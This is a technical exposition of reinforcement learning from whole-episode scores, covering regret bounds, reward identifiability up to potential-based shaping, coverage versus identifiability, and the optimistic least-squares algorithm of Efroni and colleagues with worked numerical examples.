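# Learning a reward function and a policy together from episode scores, with regret guarantees

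## Episodes, scores and regret

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act in an unfamiliar environment. In its textbook form, the agent receives a numerical reward after every action. When learning from episode scores, it instead receives a single number, label or grade for a whole episode, such as one drive or one conversation. From many such scores, it has to infer what earns reward and find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that does well. Because trial episodes can be expensive, theorists also study regret, the total reward the agent loses while it is still learning. The main theoretical results are upper bounds on regret.

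People use episode scores when nobody can write down a good reward for each step. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) gives the example of autonomous driving, where a human judge would have to score every possible response to every situation and might refuse such a laborious task or take too long over it. It also describes a user interface with several stages, where users asked to rate each stage may lose patience and give lower ratings, so that asking for the ratings distorts them. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that has to fold a pile of clothes. The right reward for each arm movement is unclear, but anyone can check at the end whether the clothes are properly folded.

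The difficulty remains even after long experience with a task. Roboticists have devised many measures of grip stability, but Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) note in *Active Reward Learning* that grasps based on these measures do worse than grasps a robot learns when a person guides its arm by hand.

### States, policies and visit counts

The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process, with S states, A actions and a horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. The agent also receives a reward with mean r(s, a), usually between 0 and 1. The sequence of states and actions in one episode is the trajectory, τ. A Markovian policy chooses actions based only on the current state and time step, while a more general policy may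 use everything that has happened in the episode so far. The value of a policy π, $V^\pi$, is the average total reward per episode under π, and $V^*$ is the value of the best policy.

Much of the theory rests on a rearrangement of that definition. Let $c_\tau$ be the list of visit counts for a trajectory: one entry for each of the SA state-action pairs, recording how often the pair occurs. The entries add up to H. Let $c_\pi$ be the average of this list under policy π, its expected visit counts (the literature speaks of an occupancy measure). Grouping the steps of an episode by state-action pair and taking the average gives

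$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h)\right] = \sum_{s,a} c_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a) = c_\pi^\top r .$$

Suppose an episode has three steps and only three state-action pairs matter, with rewards 1, 0.5 and 0. Under some policy, half the episodes visit the first pair twice and the third once, and the other half visit the second pair three times. The expected visit counts are 1, 1.5 and 0.5, and the policy's value is 1 × 1 + 1.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.75. Averaging the two possible totals, 2 and 1.5, gives the same number.

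The formula separates the policy and the environment's dynamics, which determine $c_\pi$, from the task, which r describes. An agent that knows the transition probabilities can compute $c_\pi$ for any policy before playing it, so only r is unknown. When the score is the sum of the step rewards, each episode gives one noisy linear equation in r, though these equations may never determine every entry of r.

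### Sums, passes and grades

Efroni and colleagues study the case where an episode's score is the sum of its rewards. The agent sees its trajectory and this total, which has the same linear form as the value.

Chatterji and colleagues study a coarser score, where each episode either passes or fails. They describe each trajectory τ by a known feature vector φ(τ) of length d and assume an unknown weight vector w. The episode passes with probability $\mu(w^\top \varphi(\tau))$, where $\mu(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The value of a policy is its chance of passing.

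Grades lie in between. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) models a judge who gives each episode one of L grades, numbered 0 to L − 1. Its examples are driving and stacking books on a shelf. Each grade i has its own unknown weights $w_i$, and the judge gives grade i with probability proportional to $\exp(w_i^\top \varphi(\tau))$. With two grades, this is the logistic model again. The agent tries to maximise the expected grade.

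Because of the curve in the pass-or-fail and graded models, the best policy may need to remember earlier steps, which is unnecessary when the score is a sum. For example, an agent at its last step might choose between a safe move, which adds nothing to $w^\top \varphi(\tau)$, and a gamble, which adds or subtracts 1 with equal odds. If the running total is −2, the agent passes 12% of the time with the safe move and 16% with the gamble. At +2, the figures are 88% and 84%. The best action depends on how the episode has gone, even when the current state is the same, so there may be no optimal Markovian policy.

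### The learning loop

An algorithm for this problem repeats a short cycle:

1. Choose a policy on the strength of the current estimates.
2. Play it for one episode and record the trajectory and the score.
3. Refit the reward estimate to all scores so far.
4. Update the estimated transition probabilities, if they are unknown, by counting which states followed which actions. Then plan again.

For sums, the refitting step is ordinary regression. After k episodes with scores $y_1, \dots, y_k$, Efroni and colleagues take

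$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(c_{\tau_i}^\top r - y_i\right)^2 + \lambda \|r\|^2 ,$$

where the last term, with a small positive λ, keeps the solution unique when the data are too few. For passes and grades the corresponding step picks the weights that make the observed labels most likely.

Regret measures how well the whole cycle does. If the agent plays policy $\pi_k$ in episode k, its regret after N episodes is

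$$\mathrm{Regret}(N) = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left(V^* - V^{\pi_k}\right).$$

The sum compares expected values, so a lucky score does not lower it. An agent that always uses a policy 2 points below the best has regret 2N after N episodes. Sublinear regret means the average loss per episode tends to zero.

An agent that always chooses the policy that looks best on its current estimate can fail to achieve this. Suppose two routes are worth 8 and 6 points, and the agent tries the better one once and happens to receive only 5. It then drives the 6-point route for ever, because doing so never corrects its estimate of the other. Daniel and colleagues met the same difficulty in robot learning. A reward model that learns only from the robot's first, clumsy attempts has no good attempts to learn from, so they let the policy and the reward model develop together. The policy supplies better attempts as the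 model guides it towards them.

Policy-gradient methods skip the reward estimate and adjust the policy directly, making actions from high-scoring episodes more likely. They too need a way to explore deliberately where good episodes are rare. Efroni and colleagues point out that such a method can require a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H. Suppose a chain has 30 states, each with one action that moves on and another that leads to a dead end, and only the far end gives a reward. Random choices reach the end about once in a billion episodes, while an agent that deliberately tries untested actions gets there within a few dozen.

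### Optimism and posterior sampling

Optimism is a systematic way to head for the untried. The agent keeps a set of all reward functions that fit the data reasonably well, wide where it has seen little and narrow where it has seen much. It then plays the policy with the highest value under the most favourable member of the set. (Unknown transition probabilities get the same treatment.)

To bound the regret, suppose the true reward r lies in the set, as it does with high probability. The optimistic value of the chosen policy π is then at least $V^*$, since the agent could have picked the best policy together with the true reward. The loss in this episode is therefore at most the gap between the optimistic and true values of π, which is $c_\pi^\top(\tilde r - r)$, where $\tilde r$ is the favourable reward. This loss can be large only if the set is still wide in the direction of $c_\pi$, and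 playing π produces data in that direction. After n informative episodes the width shrinks roughly like 1/√n, and 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is less than 2√N, so the total regret is of order √N.

Posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling, replaces the most favourable reward with a random one. The agent draws a reward function from a distribution centred on its estimate, with a spread that reflects its uncertainty, and plays the policy that would be best if the drawn function were correct. The draw sometimes assigns a high reward to a poorly explored policy, which the agent then tries. Efroni and colleagues show that, for sum scores, optimism requires a hard search over policies, while sampling leaves an ordinary planning problem that standard methods solve quickly. Their regret bound for sampling is somewhat larger than their bound for optimism.

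If regret over N episodes is at most C√N, the average loss per episode is at most C/√N, so a hundredfold increase in episodes cuts this bound tenfold. With C = 20, the bound allows an average loss of 2 points over 100 episodes and 0.2 points over 10,000. The constant matters as much as the square root. When step rewards lie between 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than H per episode, so a bound of SAH√N is informative only when N exceeds (SA)². With 20 states and 5 actions, that means more than 10,000 episodes, even without the logarithmic factors that papers usually hide in the notation Õ. An upper bound covers the worst case, and an agent may do much better. Sample complexity, a different measure, counts the episodes needed to output a nearly optimal policy and ignores what the agent loses along the way.

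### Scores against other kinds of feedback

Step rewards contain more information than a score, because they can be added up to give the score, but the score does not in general determine the step rewards. El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016) argue in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a score belongs to the whole trajectory, since very different trajectories, some long and some short, can end in the same state. They therefore object to treating the score as a reward for the last step and running a standard algorithm. An earlier test in *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2013) gives this objection some support. On 600 simulated restaurant-information dialogues, policies trained on two kinds of inferred step reward reached mean performances of 0.13 and 0.06, against 0.007 for a policy trained on the end-of-dialogue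 score. The 95% intervals were about ±0.1 each and overlap, so the ranking is suggestive at best.

In a comparison, a judge says which of two trajectories is better. People are better at relative than at absolute judgements, as Daniel and colleagues concede, but one comparison conveys a single bit. They cite older psychological experiments in which people could reliably transmit 1.6 to 3.9 bits about a one-dimensional stimulus, or roughly three to fifteen distinguishable levels. Scoring a hundred trajectories also orders 4,950 pairs, ties aside, provided the judge keeps to one scale. For this reason, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) ask a teacher to score a robot's full trajectories in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*. Only fine-grained scores have this advantage over comparisons, however. Chatterji and colleagues regard a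 bare pass or fail as weaker feedback than a preference.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from expert demonstrations, so it requires someone who can do the task, and it performs worse when the demonstrations are poor. El Asri and colleagues measured this effect on randomly generated decision processes with 100 states and 5 actions. They gave two demonstration-based methods the same trajectories as their own score-based method, but without the scores. To match the score-based method with 500 trajectories, one method needed a demonstrator who acted optimally in about 80% of states, and the other needed 55%. With 300 trajectories, the figures were 60% and 40%. Good demonstrations can therefore make scoring unnecessary, but they have to be better when more scored trajectories are available.

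### Reward learning before the regret bounds

Much of the early work on scores came from spoken dialogue systems. *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2012) used a telephone system that books appointments with technicians. Experts scored whole dialogues between −1 and 1, and a method called distance minimisation chose step rewards to minimise the squared error between the dialogues' total rewards and their scores.

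The 2016 paper on score-based inverse reinforcement learning gives error bounds for this regression. With n scored trajectories and d features, the expected squared error of the learned reward shrinks in proportion to d/n, and so does the squared value loss of the policy computed from it. Both bounds contain a factor that becomes very large when the trajectories hardly vary in some direction of the feature space. The paper also tests the method on appointment scheduling, using a rating model fitted to users' marks from 1 to 10. The policy learned from 1,500 simulated dialogues averaged 8.45, against 8.27 for a handcrafted one. It shortened the dialogues from 6.5 turns to 4.8, but task completion fell from 0.88 to 0.79. The same rating model supplied the training scores and the final evaluation, so the gain is weak evidence that actual callers would be happier.

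*Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr, 2016) compares the expert to an Olympic judge, who can score a performance without being able to perform it. The learned policy's loss is at most 2(δ + ε), where δ is the judge's largest error and ε is the regression's largest error. This bound holds if the average feature totals of the best policy and the learned policy can each be matched by a mixture of the scored trajectories. In a navigation task on a satellite image with 1,350 grid squares, the learned policies still averaged over 0.8 of the optimal value when a simulated judge's scores were rounded to five levels. The paper also proves that finding a policy with a prescribed feature average is NP-hard, so there is no generally efficient way to produce exactly the trajectories one would like a judge to see.

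These guarantees take the scored trajectories as given and do not count the work of collecting them. In 2014, Daniel and colleagues had already had a robot gather ratings as it learned. To save the expert's time, the robot requested a rating only when its reward model was uncertain enough relative to the noise in human ratings. A reward learned for grasping a box carried over to grasping a pestle. *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function* (Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, 2015), a journal version of this work, developed the choice of queries further.

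In 2020, Efroni and colleagues accounted for the reward lost during learning and proved regret bounds of order √N for scores that are sums of per-step rewards. Chatterji and colleagues, in work first circulated in 2021, proved bounds of the same order for pass-or-fail labels under the logistic model, which does not require individual steps to have rewards.

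## What episode scores reveal about the reward

Different step rewards can produce the same scores. If the reward for the first step of every episode rises by 0.1 and the reward for the last step falls by 0.1, every episode's total stays the same, so no number of scored episodes can show which version is true. A reward is identifiable if unlimited scores would determine it, and step rewards are often identifiable only up to changes of this kind. When the score is the sum of the step rewards, linear algebra describes these changes exactly and shows that they don't affect which policy is best unless the environment changes.

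### Rewards that fit equally well

Take a learner with unlimited data. It has seen every reachable trajectory, meaning every trajectory that some policy produces with positive probability, often enough to know its average score exactly. Under a reward vector r, that average is $c_\tau^\top r$. A second vector r′ fits the data equally well when

$$c_\tau^\top (r' - r) = 0 \quad \text{for every reachable trajectory } \tau .$$

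Two reward vectors give the same average scores if their difference is orthogonal to the visit counts of every reachable trajectory. If this fails for even one trajectory, they give that trajectory different average scores. The number of independent directions in which r can move without changing any score is therefore SA minus the rank of the matrix whose rows are these visit counts. A state-action pair that no policy can reach has a zero in every row, so its reward can change without affecting any score.

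The condition concerns averages because step rewards may be random. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the full distribution of step rewards is harder to identify than its mean. But most uses of a learned reward need only the mean.

Choosing the wrong vector among those that fit costs the agent nothing in the same environment. The expected visit counts of a policy π are an average over trajectories, weighted by the probability $P^\pi(\tau)$ of each, so

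$$V^\pi_{r'} - V^\pi_r = c_\pi^\top (r' - r) = \sum_\tau P^\pi(\tau)\, c_\tau^\top (r' - r) = 0 .$$

Every trajectory in the sum is reachable, so every term is zero. The argument doesn't assume that π is Markov, so it also covers policies with memory. Since every policy has the same value under r and r′, the two rewards have the same best policies. Any sequence of policies also has the same regret under both, so an agent can have low regret without ever finding the true reward.

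Episode scores contain more information about the reward than is needed to choose a policy. Suppose that at some step a fair coin toss sends the agent to one of two states, whatever action it takes. Raising all rewards in the first state by 0.5 and lowering all rewards in the second by 0.5 changes no policy's value, but it changes the scores of individual episodes. An expert would behave identically under both rewards, so a learner could not distinguish them using demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) characterises such changes as the rewards with zero advantage under every policy, where the advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

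Skalse and colleagues turn this comparison into a general test. A source of data is good enough for an application if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also lead to the same result in that application. Exact episode scores pass this test for finding an optimal policy in the environment where the agent collected them.

### A task with four trajectories

For example, an agent might choose offer a or b at step one and offer c or d at step two. Each offer has its own reward, which doesn't depend on the step. The average scores are 1.0 for ac, 0.4 for ad, 0.7 for bc and 0.1 for bd.

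These are four equations in four unknowns, but one is redundant. Together, ac and bd contain the same offers as ad and bc, so the fourth equation follows from the other three. The solutions are

$$(a, b, c, d) = (0.4 + t,\; 0.1 + t,\; 0.6 - t,\; -t)$$

for any number t. With t = 0 the rewards are (0.4, 0.1, 0.6, 0), and with t = −0.1 they are (0.3, 0, 0.7, 0.1). Both fit all four scores and make ac the best choice. The agent needs only the differences within each step, and these are the same for every t: a is worth 0.3 more than b, and c is worth 0.6 more than d. Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, t has to lie between −0.1 and 0, and the two vectors above are the extremes.

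The redundant equation tests the assumption that the score is a sum of step rewards. Here the averages are consistent with that assumption, because 1.0 + 0.1 equals 0.4 + 0.7. If the judge gave bd an average of 0.5 instead, no set of step rewards would fit, which would show that the score depends on something about the combination of steps.

If the agent enters a new environment that also allows the sequence aa, the two vectors rank aa and bc differently. With the first vector, aa is worth 0.8, more than bc at 0.7. With the second, aa is worth 0.6, less than bc. The difference doesn't matter as long as ac is available, since ac is worth 1.0 with either vector. But if c becomes available only after b, the best remaining options are aa and bc, and an agent that relies on the wrong vector loses 0.1 per episode, or 100 points over 1,000 episodes. Knowing the average score of aa would identify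 the right vector, because that score equals 0.8 + 2t, and t determines all four rewards.

### Potential-based shaping

The free number t is a case of potential-based shaping. Give each state s at step h a number $\Phi_h(s)$, called its potential. Then add to the reward of each step the potential of the state it leads to, and subtract the potential of the state it leaves:

$$r'_h(s, a, s') = r_h(s, a, s') + \Phi_{h+1}(s') - \Phi_h(s).$$

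Along a trajectory, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total changes only by the final potential minus the initial one. If both are zero, no score changes. In the task with four trajectories, the state between the two steps has potential t, so the rewards for both offers at step one rise by t and the rewards for both offers at step two fall by t.

Ng and co-authors proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies of any environment. The freedom to change step rewards can be useful. *RUDDER* (2018), a method for tasks with delayed rewards, redistributes an episode's total reward over its steps while keeping the total, or at least its expected value, the same for each sequence of states and actions.

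Skalse and colleagues prove that exact scores determine the reward up to shaping with zero potential at the start, and up to the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach. They work with infinite, discounted trajectories, but the argument is easy to follow for episodes of fixed length. Suppose r and r′ give every reachable trajectory the same total, and the agent reaches state s at step h by some fixed path. Because the totals agree, the difference between r and r′ in the reward still to come must cancel the difference in the reward collected so far. The difference so far does not depend on what happens after s, so the remaining difference is the same for every continuation. It therefore depends only on s and h, and can be written $\Phi_h(s)$. Comparing its values before and after one step gives the shaping formula. It is zero at the start because the full totals agree, and zero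 at the end because no reward remains.

This proof allows the reward of a state-action pair to change from step to step. If the reward must stay the same throughout the episode, fewer shaped versions are possible, because they must stay the same too. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which learns from behaviour instead of scores, notes that with time-varying rewards the ambiguity can arise at every time step. It therefore looks for the reward function that switches least often. This preference is sensible if tastes or conditions rarely change, but the data do not confirm it.

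### When random transitions help

Random transitions restrict shaping if the reward depends only on the state and action. The added term $\Phi_{h+1}(s') - \Phi_h(s)$ must then be the same for every state s′ to which the action can lead, so all those states need the same potential. Skalse and colleagues observe that this does not restrict shaping in a deterministic environment. Some shaping is still possible in most other environments.

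In a variation on the four-trajectory task, a leads to room x and b to room y, and c and d have separate rewards in each room. This gives six unknown rewards and four trajectories, and the potentials of x and y can be chosen freely. If a sometimes leads to y by accident, the restriction forces the two potentials to be equal, which removes one degree of freedom. The other remains however often the accident happens, because moving the same amount of reward from step one to step two in both rooms leaves every episode score unchanged.

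It disappears if the episode sometimes ends after step one. The end of the episode is then one of the states that can follow a, and it has potential zero, so the rooms must have potential zero too. In the original version of the task, an episode of a alone would score 0.4 under the first vector and 0.3 under the second.

More random transitions do not guarantee that episode scores determine the reward. Suppose every action can lead to every state. If the reward can vary by time step, H − 1 numbers remain undetermined in an episode of H steps, because a bonus given in all states changes the total by the same amount whether it comes at step three or step seven. If the reward is the same at every step and the agent can also return to its starting state, the scores determine the reward completely. Any change to the reward that left every score the same would have to add an equal bonus at every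 step, and H equal bonuses add up to zero only if each is zero.

### What comparisons leave open

Absolute scores have a zero point, which comparisons lack. If every episode has ten steps and the reward for each step rises by 0.1, every score rises by 1. A learner can detect this change from scores, but not from being told only which of two episodes was better. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of whole episodes leave one constant undetermined, in addition to everything that scores leave undetermined. When episodes differ in length, a bonus per step raises the scores of longer episodes more, so comparisons can reveal it, but they still cannot reveal an equal amount added to every episode's total.

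The constant does not matter for choosing among policies. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) makes the same point about learning from comparisons, where knowing every trajectory's total up to a common constant is enough to optimise a policy. The constant does matter if the agent has to decide whether to run an episode at all, for example when running one deducts 0.5 points.

The result also depends on how the judge makes mistakes. Skalse and colleagues assume that the judge confuses two episodes more often when their totals are close, according to a known formula. The frequency of mistakes then shows how far apart the totals are. A judge who never errs reveals only the order of the totals, which may not be enough to determine the best policy, even in the same environment, if outcomes are random.

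In the task with four trajectories, the order from highest to lowest score is ac, bc, ad, bd. Lowering the reward of a from 0.4 to 0.2 changes the scores to 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 but keeps the order. Suppose the agent can choose between ad for certain and a gamble that gives bc with a probability of 30% and bd otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.28 on average, so ad is the better choice under the original reward, where it scores 0.4, and the gamble is better under the altered reward, where ad scores 0.2. Episode scores distinguish the two cases, but a ranking can't because it is the same in both.

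Choices between such gambles supply the missing information about distances. They leave only the zero point and the unit of measurement open, besides the usual shaping. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the corresponding equivalence: shaping a reward and multiplying it by a positive number amounts exactly to multiplying all totals by that number and adding a constant. (Grades on a scale with several levels have a shift ambiguity of their own.)

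Comparisons can sometimes reveal more about the reward than scores do, however. If the judge can compare fragments of episodes, including a single step with no step at all, then under the same model of mistakes the comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition. Scores for whole episodes cannot do this, even without noise, so the length of what the judge evaluates can matter more than whether the judge gives a number.

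### Identifiability and coverage

Identifiability depends on the trajectories an agent could collect, while coverage depends on those it has collected. An agent that plays ac a thousand times learns that a and c add up to 1.0 but nothing about b or d, although a few other episodes would have shown how they compare.

Efroni and colleagues measure this kind of uncertainty with the quantity

$$w(c) = \sqrt{c^\top A^{-1} c}, \qquad A = \lambda I + \sum_i c_{\tau_i} c_{\tau_i}^\top ,$$

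where the sum runs over all past episodes, I is the identity matrix and λ is the small constant from the regression. The margin of error for the predicted score of a trajectory with visit counts c is proportional to w(c). For the task with four trajectories and λ = 1, it takes the following values after 1,000 episodes.

| Trajectory | 1,000 episodes of ac | 250 episodes of each of the four |
|---|---|---|
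| ac | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| ad or bc | 1.22 | 0.05 |
| bd | 1.41 | 0.05 |
| aa, in the new environment | 1.41 | 1.00 |

Varied data reduce the uncertainty about all four original trajectories. The uncertainty about aa stays at about 1.00 however many episodes the agent collects in the old environment, because the scores from those episodes do not determine t. More exploration solves a coverage problem, but it can solve an identifiability problem only if it produces new kinds of trajectory.

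The two problems also differ in their effect on regret. Missing identifiability adds no regret in the same environment, but poor coverage can leave an agent stuck on bc, which adds 0.3 to its regret in every episode. Once the agent has found ac, it has no reason to keep studying the alternatives. Each of them is at least 0.3 worse, so an agent with regret of at most √N over N episodes can play them at most √N/0.3 times, or about 333 times in 10,000 episodes. An agent with lower regret therefore learns less about the trajectories it avoids, and someone who wants an accurate reward function for later use may need to run extra episodes.

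### Taking a learned reward elsewhere

Most of the theory of transfer comes from inverse reinforcement learning. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain that any reward that fits an agent's behaviour is enough to imitate it in its present environment, but predicting what it will do in a changed environment requires the specific reward it faces. They study demonstrators who choose every action with nonzero probability and favour better ones. Even if such a policy is known exactly, one number per state remains undetermined. With S states and A actions, there are SA unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only S(A − 1) independent values because the probabilities in each state add up to 1.

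Demonstrations under a second discount rate, or in a sufficiently different second environment, determine the reward up to a constant. But a second environment can look quite different and still not help. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), identification fails if shaping the reward with some potential in the first environment and a different potential in the second can produce the same altered reward.

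With scores, too, a change in the reward stays hidden only if it is orthogonal to the visit counts from both environments. In the task with four trajectories, the order can be reversed so that the agent first chooses between c and d and then between a and b. This changes the dynamics but produces the same visit counts, so t remains undetermined. Letting the agent choose a twice adds a new combination and removes the ambiguity.

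Shaping is guaranteed to preserve optimal policies in every environment only if the bonus depends on the state the agent actually reaches. A learner that stores rewards by state and action may attach the bonus to the action instead, and its rewards can then fail to transfer. Suppose "left" earns 0.2 and leads to x, where the agent earns another 0.8, while "right" earns 0.3 and leads to y, where it earns another 0.5. The totals are 1.0 and 0.8. A learner might match these totals but assign 0.6 to "left" and 0.4 to x. If "left" now starts leading to y, its true total falls to 0.7, so "right" is better. But the learned rewards total 1.1 for "left" and 0.8 for "right", so the agent goes left and loses 0.1 per episode.

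When rewards depend on the next state, some data reveal only an action's expected reward, averaged over the states that may follow. Such data include anything that can be computed from action values, such as the behaviour of an optimal expert. If two next states are equally likely, rewards of 1 and 0 look the same in these data as rewards of 0 and 1. But if the odds change to 90 to 10, the expected reward is 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits such data can imply any expected value. Episode scores with visible trajectories avoid this particular problem because the learner sees which state followed and what the episode scored.

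Researchers often handle ambiguity about the reward by picking one with a fixed rule. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, require the one-step reward in each state, averaged over a chosen policy's actions, to equal a chosen value. Such rules are also standard in economists' models of repeated choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that these models are equivalent to a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, select a representative reward by least squares and state that this does not remove the underlying ambiguity.

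The choice of rule can decide what the agent does next. In the task with four trajectories, setting the reward of d to zero gives the first vector, which favours aa over bc. Setting the reward of b to zero gives the second, which favours bc. The regression from the previous section also has a built-in rule, because its λ term favours small rewards. With enough varied data, its estimate approaches t = 0.025, which puts aa at 0.85, but the scores do not support this answer over the others. Such a rule is a sound basis for transfer only if there is independent reason to believe it, for example if d means doing nothing and doing nothing is known to earn zero.

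Even with a correct rule, the data must cover the situations that matter, and Hao and colleagues assume separately that theirs do in both environments. They compare two ways of transferring a reward, for instance from a closed test track to city streets. The first estimates the reward and then plans with it, so errors in the estimate pass directly into the plan. The second solves the equations for both environments together, which cancels the leading effect of those errors. Both methods have the same target with unlimited data, and experiments in a simulator of sepsis treatment support the predicted advantage of the joint method. Its guarantee needs broader data, however, because demonstrations from the first environment must cover the states and actions that the best policy visits in the second.

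Hao and colleagues have only unscored transitions from the new environment, so they cannot check there whether the rule they adopted was right. An agent that learns from scores can request a few more scores. The most useful episodes to score are those whose visit counts are not combinations of the counts it has already seen, as with aa. The agent needs these extra scores only where the remaining candidate rewards imply different actions.

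## Scores that are sums of step rewards

If each score is the sum of an episode's step rewards, an agent can predict the scores of trajectories it has never tried. In the task with four trajectories, the average scores of ac, ad and bc are enough to predict the score of bd, although the rewards of the individual offers remain ambiguous.

Longer episodes increase the saving. Suppose the agent chooses between two actions at each of 20 steps, and each action has its own reward at each step. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 trajectories, and an agent that treats them as unrelated options must try every one. But 21 independent numbers determine all the scores: the score of one reference trajectory and, for each step, the difference between the two actions' rewards.

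When scores are noisy, the agent's choice of trajectories also matters. Suppose each score has random error with a standard deviation of 1. The agent could score the reference trajectory and 20 variants, each with one action changed. To predict the score of the trajectory with all 20 actions changed, it would add the variants' scores and subtract 19 times the reference score, which gives an error with a standard deviation of about 19.5. If it instead scored 24 trajectories in a balanced pattern, where every pair of actions at two different steps occurs equally often, the standard deviation would be 0.94 for any of the million trajectories.

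Efroni and colleagues built such predictions into algorithms that learn the reward while trying to keep regret low. They assume that the rewards and transition probabilities don't depend on the time step, so there are SA unknown rewards.

### The confidence ellipsoid

Their estimate is the regularised least-squares fit of scores to visit counts described earlier. It has the closed form

$$\hat r_k = A_k^{-1} \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_{\tau_i} y_i , \qquad A_k = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_{\tau_i} c_{\tau_i}^\top .$$

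Here $A_k$ is the matrix from the discussion of coverage, and A is still the number of actions. Given the trajectory, the only noise in the score comes from the step rewards. A sum of H independent rewards between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most √H/2, or about 2.2 points for 20 steps.

From a general theorem about regression with noise of this kind, Efroni and colleagues derive a region that contains the true reward after every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ/10:

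$$(r - \hat r_k)^\top A_k\, (r - \hat r_k) \le l_k^2, \qquad l_k = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4} SAH \log \frac{1 + kH^2/\lambda}{\delta/10}} + \sqrt{\lambda SA} .$$

The region is an ellipsoid centred on the estimate. Only the λ term limits its width in a direction that no trajectory provides information about, such as the one along which the free number t varies in the four-trajectory task.

The ellipsoid gives a margin of error for the value of any policy. With $w_k(c) = \sqrt{c^\top A_k^{-1} c}$ as before, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

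$$\left| c^\top (r - \hat r_k) \right| \le l_k\, w_k(c) .$$

The factor $l_k$ is the same for all policies and grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. If the agent repeats one trajectory n times, $w_k(c)$ shrinks roughly like 1/√n.

### The optimistic rule

If the agent knows the transition probabilities, its problem becomes a linear bandit, where a learner repeatedly picks a vector from a known set and receives a noisy payoff. The mean payoff is the inner product of that vector and an unknown one. Here, picking a policy $\pi$ amounts to picking its vector of expected visit counts $c_\pi$, and the score has mean $c_\pi^\top r$, where $r$ is the unknown reward vector.

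Efroni and colleagues therefore adapt OFUL, a linear-bandit algorithm that Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári published in 2011. Before episode k, the agent chooses

$$\pi_k = \arg\max_\pi \left[ c_\pi^\top \hat r_{k-1} + l_{k-1}\, w_{k-1}(c_\pi) \right].$$

This is the estimated value plus the margin of error, so it is the highest value that the ellipsoid allows.

The bound on the loss in one episode follows from three inequalities. Leaving out the episode subscripts on $\hat r$, l and w, and writing π* for the best policy,

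$$V^* \le c_{\pi^*}^\top \hat r + l\,w(c_{\pi^*}) \le c_{\pi_k}^\top \hat r + l\,w(c_{\pi_k}) \le V^{\pi_k} + 2\,l\,w(c_{\pi_k}).$$

The outer two hold because the true reward lies in the ellipsoid. The middle one holds because the agent chose $\pi_k$ over π*. Adding up the episodes gives

$$\mathrm{Regret}(N) \le 2\, l_N \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_{k-1}(c_{\pi_k}).$$

It remains to show that the uncertainties on the right add up to something of order √N.

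### The expected elliptical potential lemma

Linear-bandit proofs use the elliptical potential lemma for this step. Its argument keeps track of the determinant of $A_k$, a measure of how much the agent has learned in all directions together. An episode with visit counts c multiplies the determinant by $1 + w(c)^2$, so a trajectory with large uncertainty increases it a great deal. But visit counts add up to H, and after N episodes the determinant is at most $(\lambda + NH^2/(SA))^{SA}$. The agent can therefore meet large uncertainties only a limited number of times. In logarithms,

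$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + w_{k-1}(c_{\tau_k})^2\right) \le SA \log\left(1 + \frac{NH^2}{\lambda SA}\right).$$

If no uncertainty exceeds 1, the squared uncertainties sum to at most about SA times a logarithm. The uncertainties then sum to at most about √(SA·N), up to logarithmic factors. If they can exceed 1, the bound has an extra factor of H/√λ, which is the largest value an uncertainty w can take.

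This lemma doesn't quite fit the problem, however, because the regret bound contains the uncertainty about a policy's expected visit counts, while the matrix grows with the counts of the trajectory the agent actually followed. For example, a policy that visits one of two rooms with equal probability has an expected count of one half for each room, but each episode produces a count of one for one room and zero for the other.

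Efroni and colleagues bridge the difference with their expected elliptical potential lemma. Since $c_{\pi_k}$ is the average of the trajectory counts and w is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

$$w_{k-1}(c_{\pi_k}) \le \mathbb{E}\left[ w_{k-1}(c_{\tau_k}) \mid \text{past episodes} \right].$$

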